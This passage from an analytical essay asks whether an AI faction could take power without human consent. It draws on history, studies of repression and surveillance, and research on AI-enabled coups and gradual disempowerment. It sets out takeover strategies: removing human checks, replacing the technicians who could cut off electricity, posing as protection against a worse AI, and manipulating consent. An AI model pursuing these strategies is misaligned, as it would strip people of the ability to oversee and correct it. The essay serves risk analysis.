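The German occupation of France also tests the argument's second premise, that a ruler cannot force people to do some of the things he needs without more effort or loss than he can bear. Most French people never agreed to German rule, but Germany took an enormous amount of wealth out of the country. Economic historians can measure it fairly well because the French treasury paid much of it in regular instalments.

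### What Germany took from occupied Europe

Liberman (1996), in *Does Conquest Pay?*, concluded that a sufficiently ruthless invader can exploit an industrial society at a profit, and that a resentful vassal adds about half as much to a conqueror's economic strength as a committed ally. He examined German occupations in both world wars, the Franco-Belgian occupation of the Ruhr in 1923–24, the Japanese empire and Soviet control of Eastern Europe. Many liberal theorists had believed that the people of a modern country would be too nationalistic and too well organised for an occupier to extract more than it spent on controlling them.

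France was Germany's largest single source. Occhino, Oosterlinck and White (2006), in *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II*, give the payments for each year:

| Year | Payments to Germany (billion francs) | Share of French output |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 (part) | 81.6 | 19.5% |
| 1941 | 144.3 | 36.8% |
| 1942 | 156.7 | 36.9% |
| 1943 | 273.6 | 55.5% |
| 1944 (part) | 206.3 | 27.9% |

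The payments exclude what the Germans seized without compensation. The percentages are probably a little too high, because official output figures miss the black market. Across Europe, money from abroad covered a quarter to a third of Germany's war costs, according to Scherner and White in *Paying for Hitler's War*.

The method required surprisingly few Germans. The armistice obliged France to pay for the army that occupied it, and the Germans set the charge at 400 million francs a day, far above the real cost. They also fixed an exchange rate that overvalued the mark by at least half. German buyers could then pay for French goods with French money. The Germans let Vichy decide how to raise it, and its finance ministers covered about 30 per cent through taxes, 36 per cent through borrowing, and the rest by creating money. A French inspector of finances later remarked that the Germans had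 always paid properly, with money they had stolen, though Occhino and colleagues point out that this overlooks the looting of the first months.

Liberman thought that economic development made a country easier to exploit, because it gave the occupier more ways to pressure people and gave people stronger reasons to collaborate. A factory worker in Lille needed wages, a ration card and coal for the winter, all of which the authorities could withhold, while a peasant in the mountains could hide some grain and live on it. Evasion was also common in the west. Scherner and White cite an estimate that Dutch farmers produced 20 to 25 per cent of their output clandestinely, but they don't think such evasion greatly impeded the Germans.

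Differences between occupied countries suggest that force alone does not explain how much Germany extracted from them. The Germans were far more brutal in Poland and the Soviet Union than in the west, where they directed their worst violence at Jews and resisters, yet western Europeans contributed much more per person to the German war economy. Part of the difference is that western economies were more productive. They also had working tax offices and railway companies whose staff kept doing their jobs. But a cooperative local government could also limit what the occupier received. Denmark kept its own government until August 1943 and delivered only about a tenth of its industrial output, while France and the Netherlands each delivered between a third and a half.

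The occupation weakens the second premise but doesn't refute it. Germany got what it wanted from France without consent and with resources it could spare, but French officials collected the taxes.

Liberman also limited his claim to invaders who are willing to repress. In the Ruhr, miners and railwaymen refused to work for the French and Belgians for much of 1923. They gave up only when the German government, which had been funding their strike, ruined its currency and stopped paying them. In *Vassals can be good for you* (Times Higher Education, 1996), a review of the book, Alex Danchev objects that Liberman defines profit too narrowly. Conquest provoked coalitions that destroyed Nazi Germany and the Japanese empire, and a conqueror should count that against his gains. This is a fair objection to the book's title, but no coalition would be left to help people under an AI faction that had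 already beaten every rival. Liberman suggested that occupied Europe might still be working for the Nazis if the Allies had not come and the German army had stayed loyal.

### Why most occupations fail

Occupiers who want to withdraw and leave a friendly country behind have done much worse. Edelstein (2004), in *Occupational Hazards*, examined 24 military occupations since the Napoleonic Wars. His book of the same title (2011) extended the list to 26, of which he counted only seven as successes. He found that occupations generally succeed only if they last a long time, because rebuilding a country is slow, but that long occupations tend to provoke a nationalist reaction. Voters at home also grow tired of paying for them.

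West Germany and Japan are the best-known successful military occupations, and Edelstein thought the Soviet threat contributed a lot to both. People accepted American troops more readily when they feared another power more than the United States. An AI faction might try to exploit the same kind of fear by presenting itself as protection against a worse AI system.

Liberman and Edelstein disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they measured success differently. Liberman asked how much an occupier could take while it was there, while Edelstein asked whether it had secured its interests in a way that would last after it left. Edelstein also excluded occupiers who claimed the territory for themselves. An occupier that takes a third of a country's output every year and is hated for it has succeeded by Liberman's measure and probably failed by Edelstein's. Liberman's figures would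 be more relevant to a faction that never meant to leave and had no voters at home. Such a faction would still face the resistance that Edelstein expects from a long occupation, and it would need a way to know whom to punish.

### Why selective violence needs informers

In *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006), the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas distinguished selective violence, which punishes particular people for what they have done, from indiscriminate violence, which falls on a whole village or group. He argued that indiscriminate violence usually fails because obeying doesn't protect people from it.

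Suppose a villager has a 30 per cent chance of being shot if she feeds the rebels and a 2 per cent chance if she doesn't. She has a strong reason to refuse them. If the army shells the village at random instead, her chance of dying might be 20 per cent whether or not she feeds them, so the shelling gives her no reason to refuse. If the rebels can hide her in the hills, she may be safer joining them.

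A threat of punishment deters resistance only to the extent that resisting makes punishment more likely. The strength of the deterrent is (q₁ − q₀)F, where q₁ is the chance of punishment for someone who resists, q₀ is the chance for someone who obeys, and F is the harm from being punished.

To punish only the people who feed the rebels, an army has to know who they are. Foreign soldiers can rarely tell, but the neighbours can, so the army needs some of them to talk. Kalyvas argued that they will talk only if they expect the army to stay and protect them from revenge. He therefore predicted that selective killing would be most common where an army was clearly stronger than its enemy but not in complete control. Few people would dare to resist an army in complete control, and nobody would dare to inform where the two sides were evenly matched. He tested this on villages in the Argolid, a region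 of southern Greece that the Germans and the communist-led resistance fought over in 1943–44, and the pattern of killings broadly fitted his prediction.

On this account, coercion depends on collaboration but not on legitimacy. Many of Kalyvas's informers were settling quarrels about land, marriages or insults. A man who denounces his cousin to get the cousin's olive trees gives the occupier a useful or false name without accepting the occupier's right to rule.

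### Shelling in Chechnya and bombing in Vietnam

Jason Lyall's 2009 study of Russian artillery fire in Chechnya between 2000 and 2005 is the best-known evidence against the view that indiscriminate violence provokes more resistance. Russian gunners often fired more or less at random, partly because their doctrine was to keep the insurgents off balance and partly because they were drunk, so Lyall could compare shelled villages with similar ones that had escaped. Insurgent attacks fell by about 24 per cent in the shelled villages relative to the others. Attacks were no more frequent in villages that suffered more deaths or destruction.

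Matthew Kocher, Thomas Pepinsky and Kalyvas reached the opposite conclusion about Vietnam two years later. They used the American military's regular ratings of who controlled each hamlet in 1969 and found that bombing moved hamlets towards the Viet Cong. Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubín (2018) confirmed this by comparing hamlets with almost equal security scores. American planners used a computer to calculate the scores and rounded them to whole grades, and the air force bombed hamlets just below a cut-off more often than those just above it. The bombing increased communist activity and weakened local government.

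The studies measure different things, which may explain some of the disagreement. A drop in insurgent attacks might mean that shelling has scared off the insurgents' supporters, that the insurgents have moved to the next valley, or that they control the village so fully that they have no one left there to attack. The wars also differed. Russia had a large army in a small territory and could occupy the ground it had shelled, while the Viet Cong had North Vietnam's support. I would not put much weight on either explanation without a study of more wars, but neither result can be a general law about indiscriminate force.

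Shelling may have suppressed some attacks in Chechnya, but a second study by Lyall, in 2010, suggests that Moscow did better with men who knew the villages, which is closer to what Kalyvas found in Greece. Lyall compared sweeps of villages by Russian troops with sweeps by Chechens who had gone over to Moscow. Attacks fell by about 40 per cent after the Chechen sweeps relative to similar Russian ones. Lyall attributed this to the Chechens' ability to find out who was helping the insurgents and make believable threats against their families.

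A fall in attacks also doesn't mean that people have started working for the ruler. If the shelled villagers were too frightened to fight, they may also have been too frightened to leave their cellars and mend roads.

### Conquerors who wanted the land

A lack of consent matters only to a ruler who needs people's work, such as mending roads. The conquerors of Mexico and India needed tribute, soldiers and labour from the people they conquered. Other conquerors wanted the land or something that grew on it, and they often stopped seeking consent once they had another way to get what they wanted.

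In the early seventeenth century, almost all the world's nutmeg and mace came from the Banda Islands, in what is now eastern Indonesia. The Dutch East India Company first persuaded or pressed local leaders into contracts promising it all their spice, but the islanders kept selling to English and Asian merchants, who offered better terms and brought food. In 1621 the governor-general, Jan Pieterszoon Coen, invaded. His men executed about forty leaders and killed, enslaved or starved most of the population, and others fled by sea. Historians often estimate that about 15,000 people had lived on the islands before the invasion and that perhaps a thousand remained afterward.

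The Company divided the nutmeg groves into plots, gave them to European planters and shipped in enslaved workers from elsewhere. It needed as much labour as before, but that labour no longer had to come from people who thought the islands were theirs. The planters did not know how to grow nutmeg, so the Company kept some of the surviving Bandanese for their skill, but it did not free them.

Consent lost its value more slowly around the Great Lakes of North America. Richard White's *The Middle Ground* (1991) describes how the French and the Algonquian peoples there had to accommodate each other for more than a century, because neither could dominate and each needed the other for trade and war. The French gave presents, settled killings with gifts instead of demanding executions, and accepted the title "father" in the Algonquian sense of someone who was generous and didn't give orders. After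 defeating the French, the British general Jeffery Amherst cut back the presents. This led to Pontiac's War in 1763, and the British soon restored the presents. After the War of 1812, the United States had no serious European rival in the region and a fast-growing population of farmers. It wanted the land and had little further use for the alliances.

The United States still sought a signed treaty before it removed the Cherokees by force. In 1835 a small group of Cherokees, without authority from the Cherokee government, signed the Treaty of New Echota, which gave up the nation's land in the south-east. More than 15,000 Cherokees signed a protest, but the Senate ratified the treaty. In 1838 soldiers began to drive out about 16,000 people, of whom perhaps 4,000 died. Like the Nawab's farmans, the treaty was useful mainly for its effect on people far away, in this case in Washington.

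Rulers' need for labour did not reliably protect their subjects. During the Herero revolt in German South West Africa in 1904, the governor, Theodor Leutwein, argued against destroying the Herero because the colony needed them as cattle-breeders and workers. Lothar von Trotha, the general sent to replace him in command, drove the Herero into the desert and ordered his troops to shoot those who came back. Berlin withdrew the order after about two months, by which time most of the Herero were dead or dying. The Germans sent survivors to camps and forced them to work.

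Most of the empires we know to have bargained with the people they conquered, or ruled them indirectly, needed subjects. Their rule through local leaders, such as the curacas and the emirs, would be a reasonable precedent for an AI faction that wanted human labour. If the faction mainly wanted sites for power stations and data centres, a closer precedent would be the Banda Islands, where the Dutch killed, enslaved or drove out most of the inhabitants.

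### Facial recognition and protest in China

But if the faction does want to govern people, it has to find out which of them are resisting. If Kalyvas is right, their neighbours have some leverage because they can keep quiet, though AI surveillance might take that leverage away.

The best evidence comes from China. For *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues searched nearly three million government contracts and found 28,023 in which police and other public security bodies bought from makers of facial-recognition software. One city's police force in Heilongjiang wanted a system that could cover at least 30 million people. The researchers compared these purchases with 9,267 reports of local unrest between 2014 and 2020 from a database of news articles.

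Police bought more facial recognition software in the quarter after an episode of unrest, with only a small rise beforehand. It is harder to establish whether the software reduced protests, because police buy it where they expect trouble. The cities with the most of it might also have the most protests, even if it worked very well.

Beraja and colleagues dealt with this by using the weather, which affects how likely people are to go out and protest but which the police can't influence. They found that good protesting weather produced less additional unrest in places where the police already had a lot of facial recognition software, as expected if the software deters protest. Software that hospitals, schools and public banks had bought made no such difference, which suggests that the result wasn't simply due to richer or more technically advanced cities being calmer.

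The purchases also helped the companies. Two years after winning a first contract from police in an area with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6 per cent, and was about three times as likely to start exporting. The paper's title refers to this loop, in which repression pays for better technology, which in turn strengthens repression.

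The study is careful, but its findings are easy to overstate. Only about a quarter of the recorded events were protests, and the rest were demands and threats that reached the news. Beraja and colleagues say they do not attribute China's political stability mainly to AI. The data end in 2020, before language models could read messages and files at scale. The study may therefore understate what a ruler could do now.

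Police forces that bought more of the software later hired fewer people, and a larger share of their new hires went into skilled desk jobs. So the software replaced some police work but created a need for people who could use its results, and the forces still needed officers to go to people's homes.

### Whether cameras can replace neighbours

Camera footage can show who stood in the square, but a neighbour may know who suggested going there. Phone records, messages and payments supply much of what the footage misses, and a system that combined them might give a ruler more information about a village than any informer has.

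China still uses informers. In *The Sentinel State* (2024), Minxin Pei estimated from local governments' published figures that roughly 1 per cent of the population informs for the authorities in some way. The share was similar in East Germany in 1989, when the Stasi had about one unofficial informer for every ninety people. Pei thinks China's surveillance depends more on this organisation than on its technology. This may partly reflect habit, since a police force that has recruited informers for decades will not dismiss them as soon as it has cameras.

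Police in Xinjiang, in the far west of China, use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a system that collects data on residents and flags those it classes as suspicious. According to a leaked government bulletin, it flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in a single week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to internment camps and arrested another 706. The government had also sent more than a million officials to visit and stay with local families. The platform generated many of the names, but a very large staff gathered information, made the arrests and guarded the camps.

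The staff did little to restrain the platform's use. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared it with five other AI systems, including Russia's Sfera and systems in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and Israel. The paper found that one feature enabling authoritarian practices was users' failure to follow the rules for human review. A tired officer who approves whatever appears on the screen is, for most purposes, equivalent to an automated step. The ruler still depends on him not to refuse, but he has to look at a case before he can object to it.

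Mistakes also matter less to a ruler than one might expect. Suppose a population of a million people includes 1,000 active resisters, and a system catches 90 per cent of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 900 resisters and 9,990 innocent people, so more than nine in ten of those flagged would have done nothing. The system would still deter people very effectively if the ruler could punish everyone flagged, because the chance of being flagged would be 90 per cent for resisters (q₁ above) and only 1 per cent for everyone else (q₀).

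If he could punish only 1,000 of the people on the list and picked them at random, a resister's risk of punishment would fall to about 8 per cent. The shortage of guards would limit him more than the errors would. The ten thousand families he had wronged might eventually matter too. Karpa and colleagues describe research on Saudi Arabia which found that imprisoned online activists criticised the government less after their release, but that their arrests made their followers more hostile to it.

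### The argument that AI weakens authoritarian rulers

Some writers think that rulers who rely on AI will become less secure. *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, by the political scientist Eddie Yang, describes a "digital dictator's dilemma" in which the more a government represses people, the less its AI systems can learn about what they think. The systems learn from what people say and do, and frightened people say what is safe. Yang trained censorship models on Chinese data and found that they were less accurate when there had been more prior censorship and repression. Their accuracy fell further during crises, when people suddenly said what they meant, and adding more data of the same kind did not easily fix the problem.

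This is Kuran's problem of hidden preferences in a new setting, and it seems to me the strongest part of the case. It applies best to systems that judge opinions. A system that only works out who met whom depends less on data about what those people really believed. Yang also found that data from freer societies made the censors more accurate, and a faction that ruled everywhere would have no freer societies left to supply it.

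*Algorithmic A-Legality* argues more broadly that governments which build autonomous AI into policing and administration are handing over functions they will no longer be able to control, and that a strict dictatorship is as exposed to this as a democracy. It compares this loss of control to market crashes and to pollution blowing across a border, which no autocrat can order to stop. These are analogies, and the article gives no example of a dictator who has lost control of his own surveillance system, while officials in Xinjiang seem to have had no difficulty controlling theirs.

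The claim is more plausible as a warning about more capable systems. Few of East Germany's informers knew who the others were, so they would have found it very hard to conspire against the Stasi. A single AI system that did all their work would have all their information and could choose what to pass on. A dictator who relied on it to identify disloyal generals could not easily check its answer.

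## Rule when machines do the work

A dictator who uses AI to identify disloyal generals still needs generals. He would need fewer people if machines also commanded his troops, and fewer still if the troops were machines. The argument's fourth premise, that an AI faction would need humans to do things for it, holds only as long as ruling includes work that machines cannot do.

Machines could take over that work because somebody planned to use them to seize power, or without any such plan, because thousands of employers found them cheaper than people. An AI faction could benefit in either case.

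### A coup without soldiers

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and the plotters needed soldiers to take part or at least not intervene. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove this need. It says coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too, so even those who want to join a coup have to worry that others won't.

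If autonomous weapons obeyed one person, he would not have to persuade anybody or guess what others were thinking. He could also seize power without automating the whole army, because a few battalions have sometimes been enough when the plotters could stop other units from intervening.

Such weapons might come to obey one person through a badly designed chain of command. For example, a head of state might insist, as commander-in-chief, that they follow his orders, and the designers might never decide what the weapons should do if an order is illegal. Somebody at the company that built the AI might also have given it a hidden loyalty. A group much better at hacking than everyone else could take control of the weapons, or a group could secretly build its own.

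Officials are a check on rulers too, since they can delay an order, refuse it or tell a newspaper about it. A leader who replaced them with loyal AI systems would remove this check. He could also make fuller use of legal powers that he has too few staff to exercise, for instance by enforcing neglected rules against his opponents. After a coup, he could use machines to replace strikers and then the allies who had helped him. Selectorate theory predicts that he would stop rewarding supporters he no longer needed.

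All this assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in the relevant fields and robots that can fully replace soldiers and manual workers. Forethought acknowledged in April 2025 that AI was then nowhere near this. The argument is about what such machines would make possible, and it is much weaker evidence that armies will adopt them without safeguards.

AI has improved a good deal since then. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?* argues that Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic considered too dangerous to release to the public in 2026, makes some kinds of coup more plausible because plotters would need a smaller coalition to cause targeted disruption. But disrupting a government is much easier than ruling, and being able to shut down a finance ministry's computers does not enable a group to collect taxes.

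The plotters in these scenarios are human. Forethought adds that they might unknowingly rely on AI systems with their own goals, which would help them take power and later seize it from them. Those systems would then control a state that people had already automated.

A commenter in *AI-enabled coups*, an Alignment Forum discussion of the argument, asked why humans who had been useful to AI systems in taking over the United States would immediately stop being useful. The systems might keep using people while they gained more power. This seems right, and a human leader might be the most useful person to keep. The East India Company, for example, kept a Nawab for half a century after it had the only serious army in the Carnatic.

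### Losing influence without a plot

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose influence over their governments without anyone plotting it. People influence governments openly, by voting and protesting, but also by being needed. States have needed taxpayers, workers and soldiers, which helped push them to build schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues think people underestimate this second kind of influence because nobody has ever seen a state without it.

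A tax office might buy an AI system because it is cheaper than clerks. An army might buy autonomous weapons because a neighbouring army has them, and a minister might prefer software because it doesn't take bribes or build up a following. None of them has to intend for people to lose power. But if a government got most of its revenue from AI companies, it would lose less from neglecting schools, restricting rights or facing a general strike. Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI systems to recommend laws, draft them and interpret existing ones.

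The same applies to the police and the army. A government that recruits them from the population can't treat that population too badly, and individual officers can refuse orders. Automation weakens both restraints.

Some obvious remedies could make the problem worse. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everybody an income, people who have lost their jobs can afford food, but they depend on a state that no longer needs them. A government that wanted obedience could threaten to stop the payments. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden, because the arrangement relies on the government's continued goodwill.

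Gradual change gives people time to react. Voters who saw it coming could insist on keeping human judges and police officers. Kulveit and colleagues reply that countries which refused to automate would fall behind their rivals, and that AI companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics. This is persuasive for armies but less so for courts and benefit offices, since a country is unlikely to lose a war because it kept human magistrates.

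### Oil and democracy

No state has yet automated most of its work, but some have relied for decades on revenue that very few workers produce. Political scientists call them *rentier states*, and most are oil exporters. If governments answer to people because they need tax revenue from them, these states should be less democratic than others.

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested this on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and measured its exports of oil, gas and coal as a share of its output. He found that a larger share predicted a lower score five years later, even after he allowed for the earlier score, income, the Muslim share of the population and membership of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. On his estimate, a country with fuel exports worth 46 per cent of its output, roughly Kuwait's level, would score about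 1.6 points lower than a similar country with none.

Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but farm exports did not. Farming employs far more people than mining for the same value of exports, so this difference fits the idea that people have influence when their work is needed.

Ross suggested several ways oil might have this effect. A government with oil money can keep taxes low, so people have less reason to demand a say in how it spends them. It can buy support with jobs and favours, prevent independent groups from forming, and pay for more police and soldiers. Growth based on oil may also fail to give people the education and specialised skills that would strengthen their bargaining position. In Kuwait and Qatar, the ruling families became less accountable to the merchants after the discovery of oil. But the political scientist John Waterbury doubted the link between taxes and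 representation, because heavy taxes in the Middle East had led to revolts but not to demands for democracy.

A more general objection is that oil exporters may differ from other countries in ways unrelated to oil. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo addressed this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), using data from as far back as 1800. They compared each country with itself at different times, so lasting features such as its colonial history could not explain the result. They also worried that causation might run the other way, since a badly governed country may depend on oil because its other industries have failed. They found no general tendency for oil to make countries less democratic. Of 53 countries that relied on natural resources, they classed 45 as unaffected or better off politically. Ross had reported in a footnote that his own result disappeared when he compared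 countries only with themselves.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and found that both sides were partly right. Oil had no strong effect before the 1970s, but a clear one from about 1980. No country produced much oil before 1918, and for decades afterwards a few foreign companies took most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Governments gained control of the money in the 1970s, when many nationalised the industry. After 1980, dictatorships that produced little or no oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of those that produced at least $100 worth per person a year. When the threshold was raised to $500, the rate was five times as high.

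Andersen and Ross also found this later effect when they compared each country with itself. They pointed out that many of Haber and Menaldo's 53 countries had become more democratic, but that countries without oil had done so much faster. Any break between 1982 and 1990 gave a similar result to the 1980 break they used, and the nationalisations provide an independent reason to expect a change around then. This makes it less likely that Andersen and Ross chose 1980 because it gave the answer they wanted.

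Oil does not affect every country this way. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites Thad Dunning's finding that oil-rich countries in Latin America have on average been more democratic than their neighbours. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one. The best-supported conclusion is the narrower one that oil makes existing authoritarian regimes last longer (Ross 2013, *The Politics of the Resource Curse*).

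### Differences between oil and automated labour

Income from AI would resemble income from oil if a small workforce produced it and the government received it. But AI companies might keep most of the profits, as foreign oil companies once did. Andersen and Ross's results suggest that oil helped dictators mainly after their governments got hold of the money.

In other respects, automation might reduce a ruler's dependence on people more than oil does. Oil revenue replaces taxes, but rulers still need soldiers and clerks. Gulf rulers have spent heavily on free health care and government jobs for their citizens, presumably in part to avoid a revolt. A ruler with automated police would have less to fear from a revolt and so less reason to spend the money.

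The Gulf states also show that being needed for work does not always bring influence. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of the population and do most of the work, but they cannot vote. Although the state needs foreign workers as a group, it rarely needs a particular one, so it can deport any of them and recruit a replacement.

Oil can also make a ruler dependent on a small number of people. In the autumn of 1978, a strike by Iranian oil workers cut production from nearly six million barrels a day to about a quarter of that. Oil revenue had freed the Shah from relying on taxpayers, but he still needed a few tens of thousands of people to run the wells and refineries. A state that relied on automated labour would depend on the people who kept the machines running, until machines could do that too.

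### What machines could do by late 2026

Automation has moved much faster in offices than in physical work. A company can copy a program that answers tax queries onto ten thousand computers in an afternoon. To replace ten thousand electricians, it would need robots that could do the job, and factories to build them.

**Fighting.** No army had come close to replacing its soldiers with machines by late 2026. Machines have replaced soldiers most at the front in Ukraine, where most estimates attributed the majority of casualties to drones by 2025. In December 2024, Ukraine's Khartiia brigade reported an attack near Kharkiv that used only drones and ground robots. But people controlled those machines remotely, and many more armed, moved and repaired them. Infantry still had to hold captured ground. US Department of Defense policy, revised in 2023, requires that autonomous weapons let commanders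 and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not forbid weapons that select their own targets.

**Policing.** Surveillance systems can find many suspects, as in Xinjiang, but people still make the arrests and guard the prisons. A faction could avoid some of this physical work by having computers freeze people's bank accounts or cancel their travel permits. This would be a powerful punishment for people who depend on electronic payments, but a weaker one for a farmer who grows her own food.

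**Administration.** Governments could automate some of this work long before language models existed. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used a crude calculation to claim money back from people who had received welfare payments. Staff had previously reviewed about 20,000 cases a year, and the automated system reached about 20,000 a week. The government pursued hundreds of thousands of people for debts that it later admitted had no proper legal basis. Clerks reviewing each case might have noticed that the claims were unfounded.

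Newer systems can do far more than a fixed calculation. METR, which tests AI models, estimated in 2026 that an early version of Mythos could complete about half of a set of tasks, mostly in software, that would take a skilled person at least 16 hours. These tasks have clear instructions and results that a tester can check, whereas a tax dispute may depend on a missing receipt and a neighbour's account. People also still signed the decisions and answered for them in court. A faction that had seized power might not care about signatures, so this signing role protects people less than the physical roles do.

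**Production.** The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in the world's factories at the end of 2024. Most repeat a limited set of movements in a space that engineers have arranged for them. Amazon announced its millionth warehouse robot in 2025 but still employed about 1.5 million people. Robots are much less common on building sites and in hospitals, where the surroundings keep changing.

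**Upkeep of machines.** AI systems can monitor a power grid or a data centre and work out which part is likely to fail, but a person has to drive out and replace it. People also lay the cables and service the equipment in chip factories. An AI faction would need this work most urgently because it could not survive without electricity and chips.

In late 2026 the fourth premise was still true, but the people it referred to were increasingly manual workers. An AI faction could already have managed without many of the clerks whose obedience Weber thought a ruler needed.

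### Bottlenecks in physical work

These physical jobs could delay automation for a long time even if AI became very good at everything else. Suppose a power station takes 100 weeks to complete, 60 for design and paperwork and 40 for construction. If AI did all the office work instantly, the station would still take 40 weeks, so the project would go only two and a half times as fast. In general, if machines do a share *a* of the work instantly and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job goes 1/(1 − *a*) times as fast.

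*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts that research would speed up less in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, but expects AI labour to grow so much that industry would probably expand very fast too. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, and that this could fall below $1 with enough production. It also says that robots need significant technical progress before they match people at all tasks. For now, then, a robot's price matters less than whether it can do the job.

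The people in the remaining jobs might also have a great deal of leverage. If a power grid needs 10,000 workers, each paid $100,000 a year, a ruler who automates 95 per cent of the work can offer the other 500 up to $2 million each without spending more than before. A strike by those 500 would still cut off the power, and 500 people can organise more easily than 10,000. At first the ruler could easily replace a striker, because the 9,500 who lost their jobs know how to do the work. But the 500 would become harder to replace as the former workers retired or forgot their skills.

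Kulveit and colleagues describe how this shortage could get worse, because people have less reason to train for a job they expect machines to take, even if the machines are not ready. *Gradual Disempowerment* also presents a simplified model in which wages rise early in automation, then collapse before machines can do every task. A ruler's last few supporters fare similarly in the selectorate example.

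AI could also reduce workers' leverage without replacing them. If a system could watch through a camera and tell an untrained person which cable to disconnect, the ruler would still need a worker, but not an electrician. Workers would then be like foreign workers in Qatar, who are necessary as a group but easy to replace individually. It is uncertain how well such guidance would work in dangerous or unfamiliar jobs.

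Seizing power also requires less automation than keeping it without human help. A small automated force might capture a capital while people ran everything else. French officials and railway workers kept working under German occupation, and many electricians would probably do the same under a new ruler. The physical bottlenecks make it harder for a faction to do without human workers, but they may do little to stop a coup.

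### People who know how local systems run

Some work is hard to automate because only the people who do it know how it is done. A water engineer may know that one valve sticks in cold weather and that the official map shows a pipe in the wrong street. An AI system can't read any of this if she has never written it down.

Even a company that has mastered a process may struggle to repeat it in a new place. In 2023 the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC delayed production at its first new factory in Arizona, saying it could not find enough workers with the skills to install the equipment. It had the designs, the money and long experience, but it still sent technicians from Taiwan to train local staff. An AI faction that seized a country's infrastructure would know much less about that infrastructure than TSMC knew about its own machines.

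This gives local experts some protection, but probably only for a time. The faction could pay the water engineer to explain the system, or record what she did during a year of repairs. It could also rebuild the network in a standard form, with sensors on every valve, so that it no longer relied on her memory. The Dutch kept some Bandanese for their skill with nutmeg but did not free them. An expert's knowledge protects her best if the ruler keeps needing new things from her, as he would if the system often failed in ways nobody had seen before.

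### Machines that refuse orders

Machines themselves could refuse to help a would-be ruler. Anthropic's 2026 constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, tells them to refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power, even if Anthropic asks. It compares this to past refusals by soldiers and officials. If training AI to refuse worked, automation could make coups harder, since an AI soldier would not fear its commander or be tempted by a bribe.

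Forethought makes similar proposals for military AI. Developers should train it to follow the law and refuse illegal orders. Governments might also forbid fully autonomous weapons from firing on their own citizens, and leave it to human soldiers to suppress any revolt. Large groups of weapons could require approval from several officials before acting, and people could keep an off-switch that didn't depend on the AI's judgement.

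But military AI in 2025 followed instructions, and its human operators were responsible for staying within the law. An autonomous system would have to decide whether an order was legal, and generals may not want a weapon that can challenge their orders. In a constitutional crisis, the president and the supreme court might each declare the other's orders unlawful. A leader could also use AI to help write a convincing legal justification for a coup.

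Forethought admits that no rule for such cases is obviously safe. If the system followed the intentions of the people who wrote its rules, those people would have too much power. If it did whatever it predicted an official committee would decide, the committee could stage a coup. Human soldiers would probably ignore a supreme court that announced it was taking over the government, but a machine trained to defer to the court might not. A system that relied on its own reading of the rules might find an unexpected loophole. Forethought recommends testing the systems on very many difficult cases before any army uses them, and it accepts that testers will miss some.

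An army of copies might refuse an order together, which would stop the ruler completely. But, as in a coalition of copies, if he found an order that one machine accepted, the rest would probably accept it too. Buying weapons from several independent developers would reduce this risk, as long as their systems did not share the same flaw.

These safeguards mostly assume that a human gives the unlawful order. If the AI systems running an army were themselves the faction seizing power, they would already have abandoned any rule against it. Refusal would then have to come from people or from AI systems that the faction did not control. The technicians who could still cut off the systems' electricity would be among the most important of those people, so the faction would have good reason to replace them first.

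## Consent produced by manipulation

An AI faction that could not yet replace its technicians might try to change what they want. If it convinced them, by means they never noticed, that its rule was good for them, they would keep the electricity on without threats or high pay. The faction would still need them and they could still stop work together, so all four premises of the argument would hold. But the technicians would gain nothing from this leverage, because they would see no reason to use it.

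A ruler might be able to rely on support won by manipulation even if it doesn't count as consent. People who believed a lie for fifty years might serve the liar well, although they never agreed to what he was really doing.

### Lukes on power over what people want

Political scientists once studied power mainly by looking at who won open disputes. Robert Dahl did this in New Haven, Connecticut, and concluded in 1961 that no single elite ran the city, because different groups prevailed on different issues. Critics replied that powerful people can also keep a complaint off the agenda, so that nobody votes on it. *Power* (Lukes 2021, first published in 1974) adds a third dimension, in which people can have power over others by shaping what they believe and want, so that no complaint arises. The subjects may be unable to imagine an alternative, or may think the existing order natural or ordained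 by God.

If Lukes is right, contentment is weak evidence of consent. A tax clerk who has never thought of refusing an order looks the same as one who considered refusing and decided to obey. Lukes thinks the difference depends on people's *real interests*, meaning what they would choose if they were relatively free of the ruler's influence. Where these clash with the ruler's interests, a latent conflict exists even if nobody is aware of it.

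The idea of real interests can be dangerous, because any tyrant can claim to know what his subjects truly want. Lukes answers that the subjects must identify their interests themselves, independently of the ruler's power, for example through democratic participation. This takes the decision away from the tyrant but makes the idea hard to apply. If a faction had chosen everything its subjects had read since childhood, nobody could observe what they would want without its influence.

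The political scientist James Scott doubted that domination often changes minds. He argued that slaves, serfs and prisoners feign agreement in public and voice their dissent where their masters can't hear, so much apparent belief is what Kuran called preference falsification. Lukes (2012), an encyclopedia entry, discusses Scott's argument and also describes adaptive preferences, in which people stop wanting what they think they cannot have. This requires no deception, so a faction that looked impossible to defeat might benefit from it without any propaganda.

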